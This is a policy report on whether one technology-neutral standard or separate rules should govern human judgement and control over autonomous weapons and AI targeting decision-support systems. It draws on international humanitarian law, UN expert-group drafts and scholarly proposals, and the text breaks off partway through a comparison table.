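# Human Control over Military AI: One Standard for All Systems or Separate Rules for Each

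## The systems, the human role and the two ways of writing rules

Military targeting means deciding whom or what to attack, carrying out the attack and judging its result. Artificial intelligence (AI) is used in targeting in two main ways. Some weapons, once a person has activated them, find and strike targets by themselves. Other systems only sort through intelligence and propose targets to people, who decide what to do. States agree that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to both. They have not settled what further rules should protect human judgement and control, meaning people's ability to understand, decide on, limit and stop a use of force in which a machine takes part. They also have not settled whether the same rules can do this for both kinds of system.

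One officer at a headquarters approves an air strike on a target that software has proposed. Another launches a weapon that will circle over a stretch of the front, search for enemy radars and dive on one that no person has picked out. A single rule could require both officers to understand the machine and use their own judgement. But the first officer's mistake would be trusting a bad recommendation, while the second's would be failing to foresee what the weapon will encounter an hour later. The choice between one standard and two depends on how much that difference matters.

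### Two kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain that people give the weapon a target profile, a set of technical indicators such as a radar signature. The weapon's sensors and software then look for a match. An operator may watch the weapon and may be able to override it, but it can strike without the operator. Such a weapon does not have to use AI, and some writers class landmines as autonomous weapons. But machine learning (software that derives its patterns from data) drives the diplomatic debate, along with the prospect of weapons that can work in open, changing surroundings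 and attack individual people.

Definitions of autonomous weapons differ in their details. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found no universally accepted definition in international discussions, and diplomats have repeatedly debated whether "identify" should be included with "select" and "engage". Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that selection is the core of the definition. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from software that informs a human choice and from ordinary guided missiles, which strike a target that a person has already chosen.

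A decision-support system is software that filters, predicts or recommends in order to inform a human decision. Armed forces had such software long before modern AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same inputs always yield the same answer, and a user can check the formula by hand. The systems now in dispute extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and their users often cannot trace how an input led to an output. From here on, "decision-support system" means one that uses AI. This report focuses on the use of these systems in targeting, although armed forces also use them for supply, maintenance and forecasting.

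Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" in the systems' name. It suggests that the software strengthens the person who uses it, but they point to many instances in which the software appears to have diminished the human role.

The *Frequently asked questions* on military AI from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists both kinds of system, along with AI in cyber operations, as the applications that pose significant risks.

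### Where each system acts in the targeting cycle

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, but each doctrine divides it differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published versions, including American, NATO and Australian ones, into four phases: setting goals, finding targets and planning attacks, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back, so a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three.

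People do nearly everything in the goal-setting phase, and autonomous weapons play no part in it. Political leaders and commanders decide the campaign's purpose, and in NATO's procedure political guidance determines which sets of targets may be considered. Blanchard and Bruun judge that AI support for decisions at this level is still more an aspiration than a reality, although AI-assisted wargames may indirectly shape commanders' thinking.

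Much of the argument about decision support concerns the next phase, in which staff turn goals into lists. Under the NATO procedure that Sari sets out for the Lieber Institute, analysts locate and identify people or objects of interest, assemble information on each, test the intelligence behind it and establish whether the entity is a lawful military objective. They then nominate and rank the targets that survive. (The word nomination will serve here in a wider sense, for any person or object that a system or an analyst proposes as a target before anyone has approved an attack.)

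Software reportedly already nominates targets. It may flag a man because data on his daily habits resemble data on people already under suspicion. It may also rank the names, which affects whom an analyst looks at first. An American start-up has advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, that helps choose a munition for a given target. Some commentators expect AI to benefit civilians too, because it could map critical infrastructure near a target and so improve estimates of what an attack would damage.

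Autonomous weapons act only in the third phase, mission execution, and even then people have made many of the targeting decisions beforehand. Sari gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any particular radar is. The Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and dives on a confirmed match. If the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off the attack. Designers and operators decided in advance that active hostile radars are military objectives, compiled the library and set how confident a match must be, but they did not decide which radar the weapon would hit.

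Militaries also use decision-support systems in this phase, alongside weapons that people direct. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile-phone location data to alert operators when a target they have already chosen reaches a given place. Other software tracks moving objects or shows which weapons are available. When people have chosen the target, NATO procedure requires operators to confirm, immediately before they engage, that the person or object in front of them is the one on the validated list. The Harpy's crew cannot make this check, because the weapon does the matching on board.

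In the assessment phase people judge what the attack achieved, and software can help them to estimate battle damage and to prepare after-action reports.

### Executing a decision and informing one

The basic difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system is the machine's role in the decision, however sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon executes a targeting decision. People decide in general terms about a type of target, and the weapon turns that decision into an attack on a particular object. A decision-support system informs a targeting decision by giving its output to a person, who decides about the particular target. If each system mistakes a civilian lorry for a rocket launcher, the weapon will strike the lorry unless something prevents it, while the software's mistake does no harm until somebody believes it and acts on it.

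Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems require different skills of their users. The user of an autonomous weapon makes the main assessment before activating it, and must foresee whether that assessment will hold throughout the area and period in which the weapon operates. Safeguards for these weapons have therefore concentrated on limiting target types, duration and area, and on giving operators the means to intervene. The user of a decision-support system must know when to disbelieve its output. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that safeguards for these systems must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard an output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, makes this harder. So does the speed that armed forces want from these systems, because it leaves users less time to re-examine an output.

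Decision-support systems inform decisions, but their influence is no smaller than that of autonomous weapons. They are used in more phases and affect the judgement on which everything later depends. Blanchard and Bruun regard their effect on the human role as in a sense the more complex and wide-ranging. The distinction between informing a decision and making it holds only as long as the person really decides. An officer who approves each recommendation as it arrives leaves the selection to the machine. Some equipment also changes category with a setting, such as the Patriot air-defence system, which has manual and automatic firing modes.

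### Two meanings of "technology-neutral"

Lawyers call a rule technology-neutral when it states a duty or a result that applies whatever technology is used. A technology-specific rule sets requirements tailored to one technology or one kind of system. In the debate on military AI, "neutral" can mean two things, and a drafter who confuses them will misjudge what a text covers.

A rule can be neutral about technique, so that it applies whether the machine relies on machine learning, hand-coded rules or a mechanical trigger. A rule can also be neutral across kinds of system, so that it binds the officer at the screen and the officer at the launcher in the same words. Neither property implies the other.

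The most important current text is a set of elements for a possible instrument, which the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons ("the expert group" from here on) adopted in September 2026. The expert group dates from 2016, works by consensus and operates under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty in force since 1983 through which states ban or restrict particular weapons in separate protocols. In November, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the states party to the convention gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument.

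The expert group has mostly stayed neutral about which technology a weapon uses. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the United States showed the group the definitions in its own defence policy as an example of careful thought, while granting that the group's purpose might differ. Those definitions depended on whether people could rely on the weapon to select and engage targets, not on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning was. In the September 2026 debate, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Nigeria's delegate praised the draft characterisation of these weapons as "technologically neutral" because it turned on the capacity to identify, select and engage. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later gave durability as a reason for the wording, describing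 a characterisation that seeks to "withstand the test of time" in the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The group's work is also specific to weapons. Its mandate concerns emerging technologies "in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", and software that recommends a target to an officer falls outside the group's characterisation of those systems because it does not engage the target itself. Some delegations have connected such decision support with autonomous weapons. A United States statement on *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) listed the use of these technologies to inform decision-making alongside their use in weapons that choose targets. The group still wrote its elements for weapons. The General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain takes the opposite approach, covering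 only AI but applying across the systems that use it.

Drafters can probably ignore the technique a system uses more easily in rules on weapons than in rules on decision support. If a weapon picks out its own target, the legal difficulty is much the same whether a neural network or a lookup table made the match. An equally broad rule on decision support would cover a program that computes an aircraft's range and most of the spreadsheets in a headquarters, so the drafter would have to narrow it in some other way, for instance to software that nominates people or objects for attack. Blanchard and Bruun add that a forum that ignores technique may overlook problems specific to AI and may miss what regulators have learned about AI in medicine and policing. But people over-trusted automated systems before machine learning arrived, and a rule confined to AI would leave those systems out.

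### The case for general rules and the case for specific ones

The argument over technology-neutral law is older than military AI, and scholars of law and technology worked out much of it in debates about regulating the internet. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), Bert-Jaap Koops showed that people who asked for neutral rules wanted several things. They wanted the law to govern effects and leave the choice of means open, to treat equivalent conduct the same online and offline, to favor no technology over its rivals, and to stay usable without being rewritten every few years.

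Durability matters in rules for weapons because a treaty takes years to negotiate and software changes in weeks. Sari notes that tasks operators perform today may pass to a machine tomorrow, and writes that rules matching the present division of labour "will age quickly". A duty to verify a target would still apply after a machine took over the operator's tasks, but a duty on the operator to press a particular button would not.

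Equal treatment matters because the victim is in the same position whether a weapon misidentifies the lorry or an officer approves a false nomination. A law that demanded real care in one case and little in the other would need a good reason. It would also give armed forces a motive to move work into the less regulated category. Neutral rules close this loophole. If strict limits apply only to weapons that select targets themselves, a state can keep a person in the chain who only clicks to approve targets, and claim that the limits do not apply.

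But as Koops observed, the more a rule abstracts from actual technology in order to last, the less specific it is about what people must do. The expert group's drafts have this problem. They call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Sari reports that delegations have repeatedly complained that the phrase is vague and that different states understand it differently. A rule this general may last for decades because nobody can show that anyone has broken it. Sari would still leave the phrase undefined, because he thinks a shallow definition would be worse than none.

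Specific rules are easier to follow and verify. A commander can comply with limits on how long a weapon may operate, over what area and how many times it may strike, and an inspector can check the settings afterwards. Specific rules can also address the risks particular to each kind of system. The ability to deactivate a weapon in flight is a safeguard if the weapon meets something unforeseen, but it does not help an analyst who has misread a ranked list and needs to see the evidence behind the ranking, with enough time to examine it. If a drafter insists on identical requirements for both kinds of system, the rules will either impose measures that serve no purpose for one of them or be worded loosely enough to suit both.

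Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), gives a way to tell when a special rule is worth having. She sorts the legal problems that follow technical change into four types: new conduct may need its own rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, an old rule may cover too much or too little, or an old rule may have lost its purpose. Only some of these problems justify new law for a new technology, and uncertainty may need only an authoritative interpretation. On this approach, the novelty of AI does not by itself justify a special rule. The drafter has to show what existing law fails to do about autonomous weapons and, separately, about decision support, and the answers may differ.

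The risk with separate rules is that they diverge. Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems overlap in use, so two texts may cover the same equipment. Blanchard and Bruun warn of duplicated effort and contradictory regimes.

### How the laws of war already combine the two

States have never settled on one of these methods in international humanitarian law. Its general rules are neutral in both senses. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from military targets, refrain from attacks that would cause disproportionate civilian harm, and take precautions, whatever they fight with. States did not write these duties for software when they adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, but the duties applied to it without amendment. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's provisional draft of December 2025, restates the principle that humanitarian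 law governs the weapons of the past, present and future "regardless of the technology used".

States have supplemented the general rules with treaties on specific weapons where they thought those rules left too much open to argument. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons alone has protocols on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Because the 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, nobody has to argue case by case about whether the suffering they cause is unnecessary.

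The protocol on incendiary weapons shows how the method fails. It defines an incendiary weapon as one designed primarily to set fire to objects or burn people, and it excludes munitions whose incendiary effect is incidental. Smoke shells containing white phosphorus cause terrible burns, but the protocol's special limits do not cover them because they are designed to make smoke. The general duties still apply, so an army that fires white phosphorus into a populated street must distinguish military targets from civilians and weigh the harm to civilians. The expert group seems to have avoided a similar gap in 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair said that the characterisation of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, and that the group considered but did not adopt proposals based on design purpose or primary function.

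The December 2025 draft has the same two layers, restating general law first and then adding measures for autonomous weapons. States altered the wording before they adopted it, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references to design, development and predictability among the cuts. The draft therefore cannot be relied on for the final terms, though it shows how the drafters worked. Its measures that limit the area of operation, cap the number of engagements or require a means of deactivation do not sensibly apply to the list of recommended targets on the officer's screen. But the draft also asks states to train users in what a system can and cannot do, to provide interfaces that people can understand, and to prevent automation bias as far as possible. A drafter could apply these measures to decision-support software with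 almost no change in wording.

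## Stating the duty that people keep whatever the system

The law on attacks applies whatever the weapon, so a drafter who wants one human duty for every system can start there. It is harder to establish whether that law also requires a person to control the machine, and much of the dispute over wording comes from that uncertainty.

### What the law requires of an attacker

Distinction requires attackers to attack only fighters and military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship meets the first condition by its nature. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus, which meets that condition only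 while it serves soldiers. Once the bus goes back to carrying only civilians, it is a civilian object again, though its shape and heat signature have not changed. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that the person is.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The protocol has no formula for "excessive". The attacker has to forecast and compare, for example, the deaths in a row of houses and the value of cutting a supply road.

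Article 57 of the protocol, on precautions, turns these principles into tasks for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. The article also requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, but does not specify who must do so.

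These duties require an officer at headquarters who receives a target nomination from software to treat it as one piece of evidence and check it as far as is feasible. An officer who launches a weapon that searches for its own targets has no particular target to check. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that this officer must instead assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, and allow for foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this possible only if strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small.

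The usual authority for applying old duties to new weapons is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The court concluded that the principles of humanitarian law apply to nuclear weapons, even though most of those principles existed before the weapons were invented. To conclude otherwise would contradict the humanitarian character of principles that apply to all kinds of weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". The expert group's December 2025 draft borrows this language.

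The opinion also shows that that answer may settle little. The judges agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with humanitarian law. They then split seven to seven on what this implied, and the president's casting vote carried the conclusion that such use would generally be unlawful. The court could not say definitively whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

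The attacker's duties apply to the attack and bind whoever plans or decides upon it, whether the information came from a scout or a neural network. It therefore matters less that the opinion concerned weapons and that a program that ranks names is not obviously one.

### From applicable law to human control

Even Russia, which opposes new restrictions, told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, according to the UN's automatic transcript. Many advocates go further and conclude that the law requires human control over every such system. That conclusion depends on several more steps, some weaker than others.

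The December draft affirms that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy points out that the treaties rarely refer explicitly to a human decision-maker, and that Article 57 is one of the few evident places where they do. Experts widely assume such a person everywhere else. But a person who bears a duty may still use a tool to perform it, so responsibility alone does not establish how much of the work a person must do. For example, a commander must verify a target, and the word "verify" does not rule out using a sensor.

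The ICRC therefore argues that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose human judgement about the particular context, and that people cannot delegate the decision that an attack is lawful to a machine process. The wording of the law gives this some support, because "excessive", "feasible" and "doubt" have no fixed measure, and somebody has to decide what they mean in each attack.

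The opposing argument is that a machine might comply better than a person. Russia claims that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm. Greipl reports a related claim from AI scientists and business leaders that algorithms apply rules more neutrally than people because they remove human bias and error. If so, militaries might better meet the duty to take feasible precautions by relying less on human judgement. Greipl thinks lawyers have made this argument too easy by imagining the ideal decision-maker as a detached, perfectly rational person, whom a machine could seem to outdo. Real systems contain their developers' assumptions. Software that looks for threatening movement may flag a civilian who walks differently because of a disability, and an officer who shares the developers' assumptions about movement will not notice the mistake.

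Neither side of this exchange offers measured error rates. Even if a machine did prove more accurate at recognising launchers, that would help with only part of the problem, because whether destroying the launcher is worth the expected civilian deaths is a decision about values.

The next step, from judgement to control, is the weakest. Even if a person must judge each attack, the law does not plainly require the judgement to come at the last moment, or the person to keep control of the weapon afterwards. The best textual basis for continuing control is the duty to cancel an attack when a mistake becomes apparent, since a mistake can become apparent only if someone is watching. But gunners cannot recall a shell either, and nobody thinks artillery unlawful for that reason. However, AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the ICRC contrasted the unpredictability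 of autonomous weapons with the distinct and predictable trajectory of a bullet. Similarly, the gunner has at least chosen where the shell will land. This difference is a good reason to require either close limits beforehand or a means of intervening later, but it does not show that the law always requires both.

Existing law thus supports a duty of human judgement about attacks much more firmly than a duty of human control over systems. The ICRC's position fits this reading. It derives some limits from existing law, and its working paper also asks for prohibitions that go further, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. States on both sides of the debate over new rules cite the same duties. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, Russia and the United States argue that existing law suffices, while other states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability.

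### The competing phrases

States and campaigners have tried to describe the human role in a few words, but their main proposed wordings differ in almost every respect that matters to a drafter.

| Wording | What it demands | Of whom | When | Over which systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" (campaigners and scholars, from 2013) | Control that is more than a formality | A human, not further identified | Not specified | Autonomous weapons originally; some scholars go further |
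| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (US Directive 3000.09) | A design that allows people to exercise judgement over the use of force | Commanders and operators | Not specified | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (expert group, December 2025 draft) | As much judgement and control as legal compliance needs in the context | States, acting through a chain of command | In use and across the life cycle | Lethal autonomous weapons |
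| "Effectively and appropriately oversee" (US-led Political Declaration, 2023) | Oversight of development and deployment | Senior officials | Mostly before any particular attack | Military AI with high-consequence uses, including weapons |
| "Human oversight" (REAIM Call to Action, 2023) | Oversight of the use of AI systems | Not specified | During use | Military AI in general |

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal review, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control". The group chose "meaningful" to exclude perfunctory control, such as that of an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and people who use the phrase have had to explain the word ever since. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots treats an adequate understanding of a system's effects in its context of use as a key component of such control. That understanding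 depends on whether the system is predictable and explainable, so the phrase places conditions on the machine as well as on its user. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Meaningful Human Command* that the debate over the phrase's meaning has still not reached consensus.

The American phrase sets a weaker requirement. "Levels" implies that the amount of judgement varies, and a low level may be appropriate. The directive's requirement also applies to the design of weapons, which must *allow* commanders and operators to exercise judgement. The department adds an approval procedure for some weapons. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, writes for the Modern War Institute that the language is "deliberately flexible" about where and how people exercise the judgement.

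The expert group combined "judgement" and "control" in one phrase and tied the amount of each to the context. Its chair then had to ask delegations what they thought they had agreed to. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists some of his questions, including whether the phrase acknowledges that people can sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects a target by itself, and which contextual factors should determine how much they exercise and when. A negotiator who supports the phrase without answering these questions may be supporting either close supervision or a careful decision at launch.

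The two broad political texts use a different vocabulary. Bode (2025) quotes both in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, which traces how human control became a recognised principle without acquiring definite content. The Political Declaration gives the task to senior officials, who may oversee a programme well without knowing about any single strike. It separately calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to make informed judgements about it, but this is only a duty to train them. The Dutch government began REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023. The first REAIM Call to Action refers to human oversight without specifying who should exercise it. The *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 summit in Seoul addresses attacks more directly, calling for appropriate human involvement, including measures on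 judgement and control over the use of force.

The phrases that cover decision support also require the least of the people nearest to an attack. This is probably because states accept a wide scope more readily when the duty is light and the text does not bind them.

A drafter also has to choose between "judgement", "control" and "oversight". Judgement is a person's assessment of whether and how to attack, control is power over what a machine does, and oversight is supervision of work that others do. A technician who can switch a weapon off but does not know what it has detected has control without judgement, while an analyst who has studied a target nomination for two days but cannot recall the missile has only judgement. Judgement fits both kinds of system best, because a person can control a weapon in flight, but someone reading a recommendation on a screen has little to control and can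 only assess it.

### What became of the expert group's phrase

The expert group's wording changed repeatedly. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that the draft of 8 November 2024 already described human control and judgement as essential to the use and effects of these weapons. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS draft contained the longer phrase in three places, all outside the part that restates general law.

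The draft used softer verbs for this duty than it did elsewhere, where it used "must" and "it is prohibited". It said that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that use and effects comply with international law, and that states "should" ensure it across the life cycle and through a list of measures. Any content the phrase had came from that list, which began with a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. The other measures concerned the weapon and its settings.

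The group's secretariat circulated a draft final report in July 2026 and a revised one on 3 September, according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Between the two drafts, delegations argued over the adjective "human". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement by Bonnie Docherty, urged states to link it to both "judgment" and "control".

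It appears that they did not. According to the transcripts, the chair spoke of "control and human judgment" when he presented the adopted text a week later, and Türkiye's delegate used the same words on the night of adoption. Neither said "context-appropriate". Automatic transcripts are not official records, and Human Rights Watch summarised the result as an affirmation that compliance requires "human control and judgment". But if the transcripts are right, a state could use the new word order to argue that software which keeps a weapon inside its programmed limits supplies the control, and that a person need supply only the judgement. Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version narrowed the reference from all international law to humanitarian law alone and dropped ethical considerations. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in changes at the last minute, some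 of them fundamental.

Türkiye's delegate then said, according to the United Nations transcript of the session, that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. She added that provisions containing "must" reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it declined to accept that these provisions express settled customary law.

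One state's statement does not fix the meaning for the others, but it shows how a government can accept the phrase and concede very little. On Türkiye's reading, the text creates no new obligation, so Türkiye must keep human judgement and control only if existing law already requires it. Russia kept similar freedom by calling human control an important element in compliance while insisting that states decide its forms and methods for themselves. The agreed text, which is not binding, therefore does not resolve the disagreement about what existing law implies.

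### Extending meaningful human control to decision support

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) make the most direct case for applying the campaigners' standard to software that advises people. Such software formally leaves the decision with a person, but they argue that the person may be unable to use that authority, chiefly because of speed. They work through two cases.

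In nuclear early warning, less than thirty minutes typically pass between a missile's launch and its impact. Supporters of AI hope that processing sensor data faster will give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. A system with excellent average accuracy can still report an attack that is not happening, and it can make errors that no human observer would. Because a false alarm could do so much harm, people must check the warning, and checking an opaque system may take up all the time that the software saved.

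In Gaza, according to Amoroso and colleagues, commanders created the shortage. Their paper relies on reports in the magazines +972 and Local Call, which cited anonymous Israeli sources. The sources said that target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, that superiors judged reviewers by output, and that reviewers spent about twenty seconds checking some of the people the software had marked. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice breached the duty to take precautions. They go further and infer from a reported error rate of roughly 10 per cent that Israel accepted the virtual certainty of hitting unlawful targets.

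That second inference needs more support than they give it. A 10 per cent error rate in nominations becomes a 10 per cent error rate in attacks only if reviewers catch no errors. Human analysts also make mistakes, and the law requires feasible verification, not perfection. The reported twenty seconds support the argument better than the error rate does, because they suggest that reviewers had little chance of catching errors. All of this depends on the accuracy of press accounts citing unnamed soldiers.

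The general argument does not depend on Gaza. In earlier work on autonomous weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini gave people three roles: to act as a fail-safe when the machine errs, to be accountable, and to exercise moral agency. They consider the fail-safe role the crucial one for decision support. They argue that a person without the time or the freedom to disagree does not act as a fail-safe, even if that person formally takes the final decision.

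They state the duty by adapting a standard for autonomous weapons drawn from the ICRC's 2021 position. Under that standard, people must be able to assess whether a weapon is confined to lawful targets and to intervene if necessary, which requires limits on duration, scope and scale. For decision support, people must likewise be able to check whether the system's picture of the world is correct, form a considered view of its recommendation, estimate the real effects of acting on it, and filter its advice.

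Three kinds of measure would put this into practice. Interfaces should be designed for the limits of human attention and should slow people down at high-stakes decisions. Commanders should state who is responsible at each stage, from design to operation. Training should teach scepticism as well as procedure, partly because users tend to accept advice that confirms what they already believe. Amoroso and colleagues want extended control included in a treaty, but they doubt governments will agree on one soon, so they propose national military manuals as the second-best option.

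The proposal identifies a real gap, but its two requirements share a purpose and little else. Amoroso and colleagues extended the reason for human control, which is that someone must be able to catch the machine's mistakes, but they had to write new content for the requirement. A general clause can state that shared reason and require that people have the means to act on it, but it cannot set out those means in a single list.

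### Control by designers and by commanders

Santoro thinks that advocates of human control are wrong to look for it in last-minute intervention. He argues that such intervention is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because time is short and the operator is tired, frightened and poorly informed. He imagines soldiers who have a report linking a threat to a white van and then see a white van. If cues such as the van's route and timing are systematic enough to guide a soldier's judgement, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too novel for the model, he sees no reason to expect one person under pressure to do better.

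Any method of deciding about the van will sometimes miss a real attacker and sometimes kill a family. Santoro holds that political and military leaders should decide beforehand how to balance these errors, and that a system will apply that balance more consistently than individuals can. During operations, people's role is to watch for signs that the system as a whole is failing. Responsibility extends to engineers and procurement officers, and the usual distinctions between honest mistake, negligence and intent still apply.

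Santoro offers reasoning and an invented example rather than trials, and he assumes that the operator has no more information than the system, which is often untrue. A headquarters officer may know from a phone call that the van belongs to a clinic. Leaders also cannot weigh a particular attack's expected harm against its advantage in advance, because the facts they would need do not exist yet. They can set the tolerance for error, but somebody still has to notice that the street has filled with people. Santoro's objection is strong, however, against a rule that relies wholly on a human click at the end. It applies to decision support as much as to weapons, because whoever sets the confidence threshold above which software nominates a person has already decided a great deal.

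Hepworth and colleagues want to replace the word "control" instead. They explain that command, in military doctrine, includes responsibility, authority and accountability, and that commanders decide and lead. Control is narrower and concerns the execution of orders. They think "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and encourages micromanagement. They propose "meaningful human command", modelled on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest.

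This describes how many Western forces prefer to operate, and it places the duty on people with the power to refuse a task. The analogy fails because a machine, unlike a subordinate, has no obligation to obey the law of war. A lieutenant who chooses a target under a general order is a second legally responsible person, and can refuse to fire on a bus that turns out to be full of children. If the commander leaves the choice to a weapon, no legally responsible person makes it unless the commander's own assessment was thorough enough to cover the result. Hepworth and colleagues seem aware of this difficulty, because they mark several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines.

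Greipl treats control as spread over a system's whole life, from the decision to invest in it to the evaluation after its use, which avoids having to choose a single place for control. Drafters can accept this without accepting Santoro's conclusion. A rule should cover design and command choices because they shape what the person at the end can do, but that does not mean a good earlier choice can replace a judgement about the attack.

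### A general clause and what it leaves open

The remaining objection to any general wording is that a phrase broad enough to cover every system cannot settle a particular case. A superior could claim that the reviewer's twenty seconds count as "human oversight", and as an "appropriate" level of judgement given the pace of the campaign. A critic would deny that such a review is "meaningful". Neither could prove the point from the phrases alone.

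Bode's research suggests that practice fills the gap, and often lowers the standard. Navies have used air-defence weapons with automatic targeting since the Cold War. In the French Crotale system, for example, the operator has only limited time to override what the software has selected. Bode argues that by long treating such arrangements as normal, states have quietly defined what counts as enough control. Manufacturers can also change how they describe a system. The Turkish company STM advertised its Kargu-2 drone as having autonomous and manual modes. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it to attack autonomously, the company insisted that an operator performs the missions in full.

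Vagueness is not fatal in itself. "Feasible" and "excessive" are vague too, and armies, courts and military manuals have worked with them for decades. A general clause can still exclude the clearest abuses and show whom to question after an attack. It does this better if it names the people, the act and the conditions for performing it, instead of relying on an adjective. A clause along these lines would cover both officers:

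> When armed forces use a system that selects, attacks or proposes targets, the people who plan, decide upon or carry out an attack shall themselves judge whether it is lawful. The state shall ensure that they have the understanding, information, time and authority to make that judgement, to refuse or limit the attack and, where feasible, to stop it. Neither a system's output nor prior approval of the system replaces that judgement.

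The clause places the duty on the people named in Article 57 and adds those who carry out the attack. It uses "judgement" rather than "control" because the word has a firmer legal basis and fits both kinds of system. Its conditions are close to those Amoroso and colleagues ask for. Under the last sentence, decisions by designers and senior officials are important but not enough. The clause does not mention AI, so it applies regardless of technique as well as kind of system.

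It does not define how specific the judgement must be. "An attack" could mean one strike, or everything a loitering weapon does in an hour over ten square kilometres, and an officer who assesses that whole hour may know nothing about any single target. It also does not define how much time is enough. A ship's crew under missile fire has seconds, so the crew would have to make its judgement when it switches the defences to automatic. That reasoning is sensible at sea, but a commander could misuse it to excuse a hurried review of names in a city, where no incoming missile limits the time for review.

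It is also unclear exactly what "proposes targets" covers. It includes producing a ranked list of people, but may or may not include producing a map that shades some districts red. "Where feasible" leaves open whether a state may buy a weapon that nobody can recall. A government could also adopt the clause with a statement like Türkiye's, that it adds nothing to existing law. To judge whether the reviewer with twenty seconds had complied, an inspector would still need a further rule written for reviewers.

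## Deciding which systems a rule covers

An inspector enforcing a duty for any system that "selects, attacks or proposes targets" must first decide whether a particular machine is one. Drafters can define coverage by technique (whether the system uses AI), by function (whether it attacks without further human input) or by consequence (what decision it contributes to). The choice matters because the same equipment is often covered under one test but not another.

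### Seven cases under three tests

The table applies the tests to a sensor-triggered mine, the American Patriot air-defence system in each of its firing modes, a loitering munition and three kinds of software. The software includes a language model, which produces text after training on large amounts of it, and a classifier, which sorts its input into categories, here missile launches and everything else.

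| System | Technique: does it use AI? | Function: does it attack without further human input? | Consequence: what decision does it feed or carry out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-triggered mine | Usually not | Yes | Carries out the decision of the soldiers who laid it |
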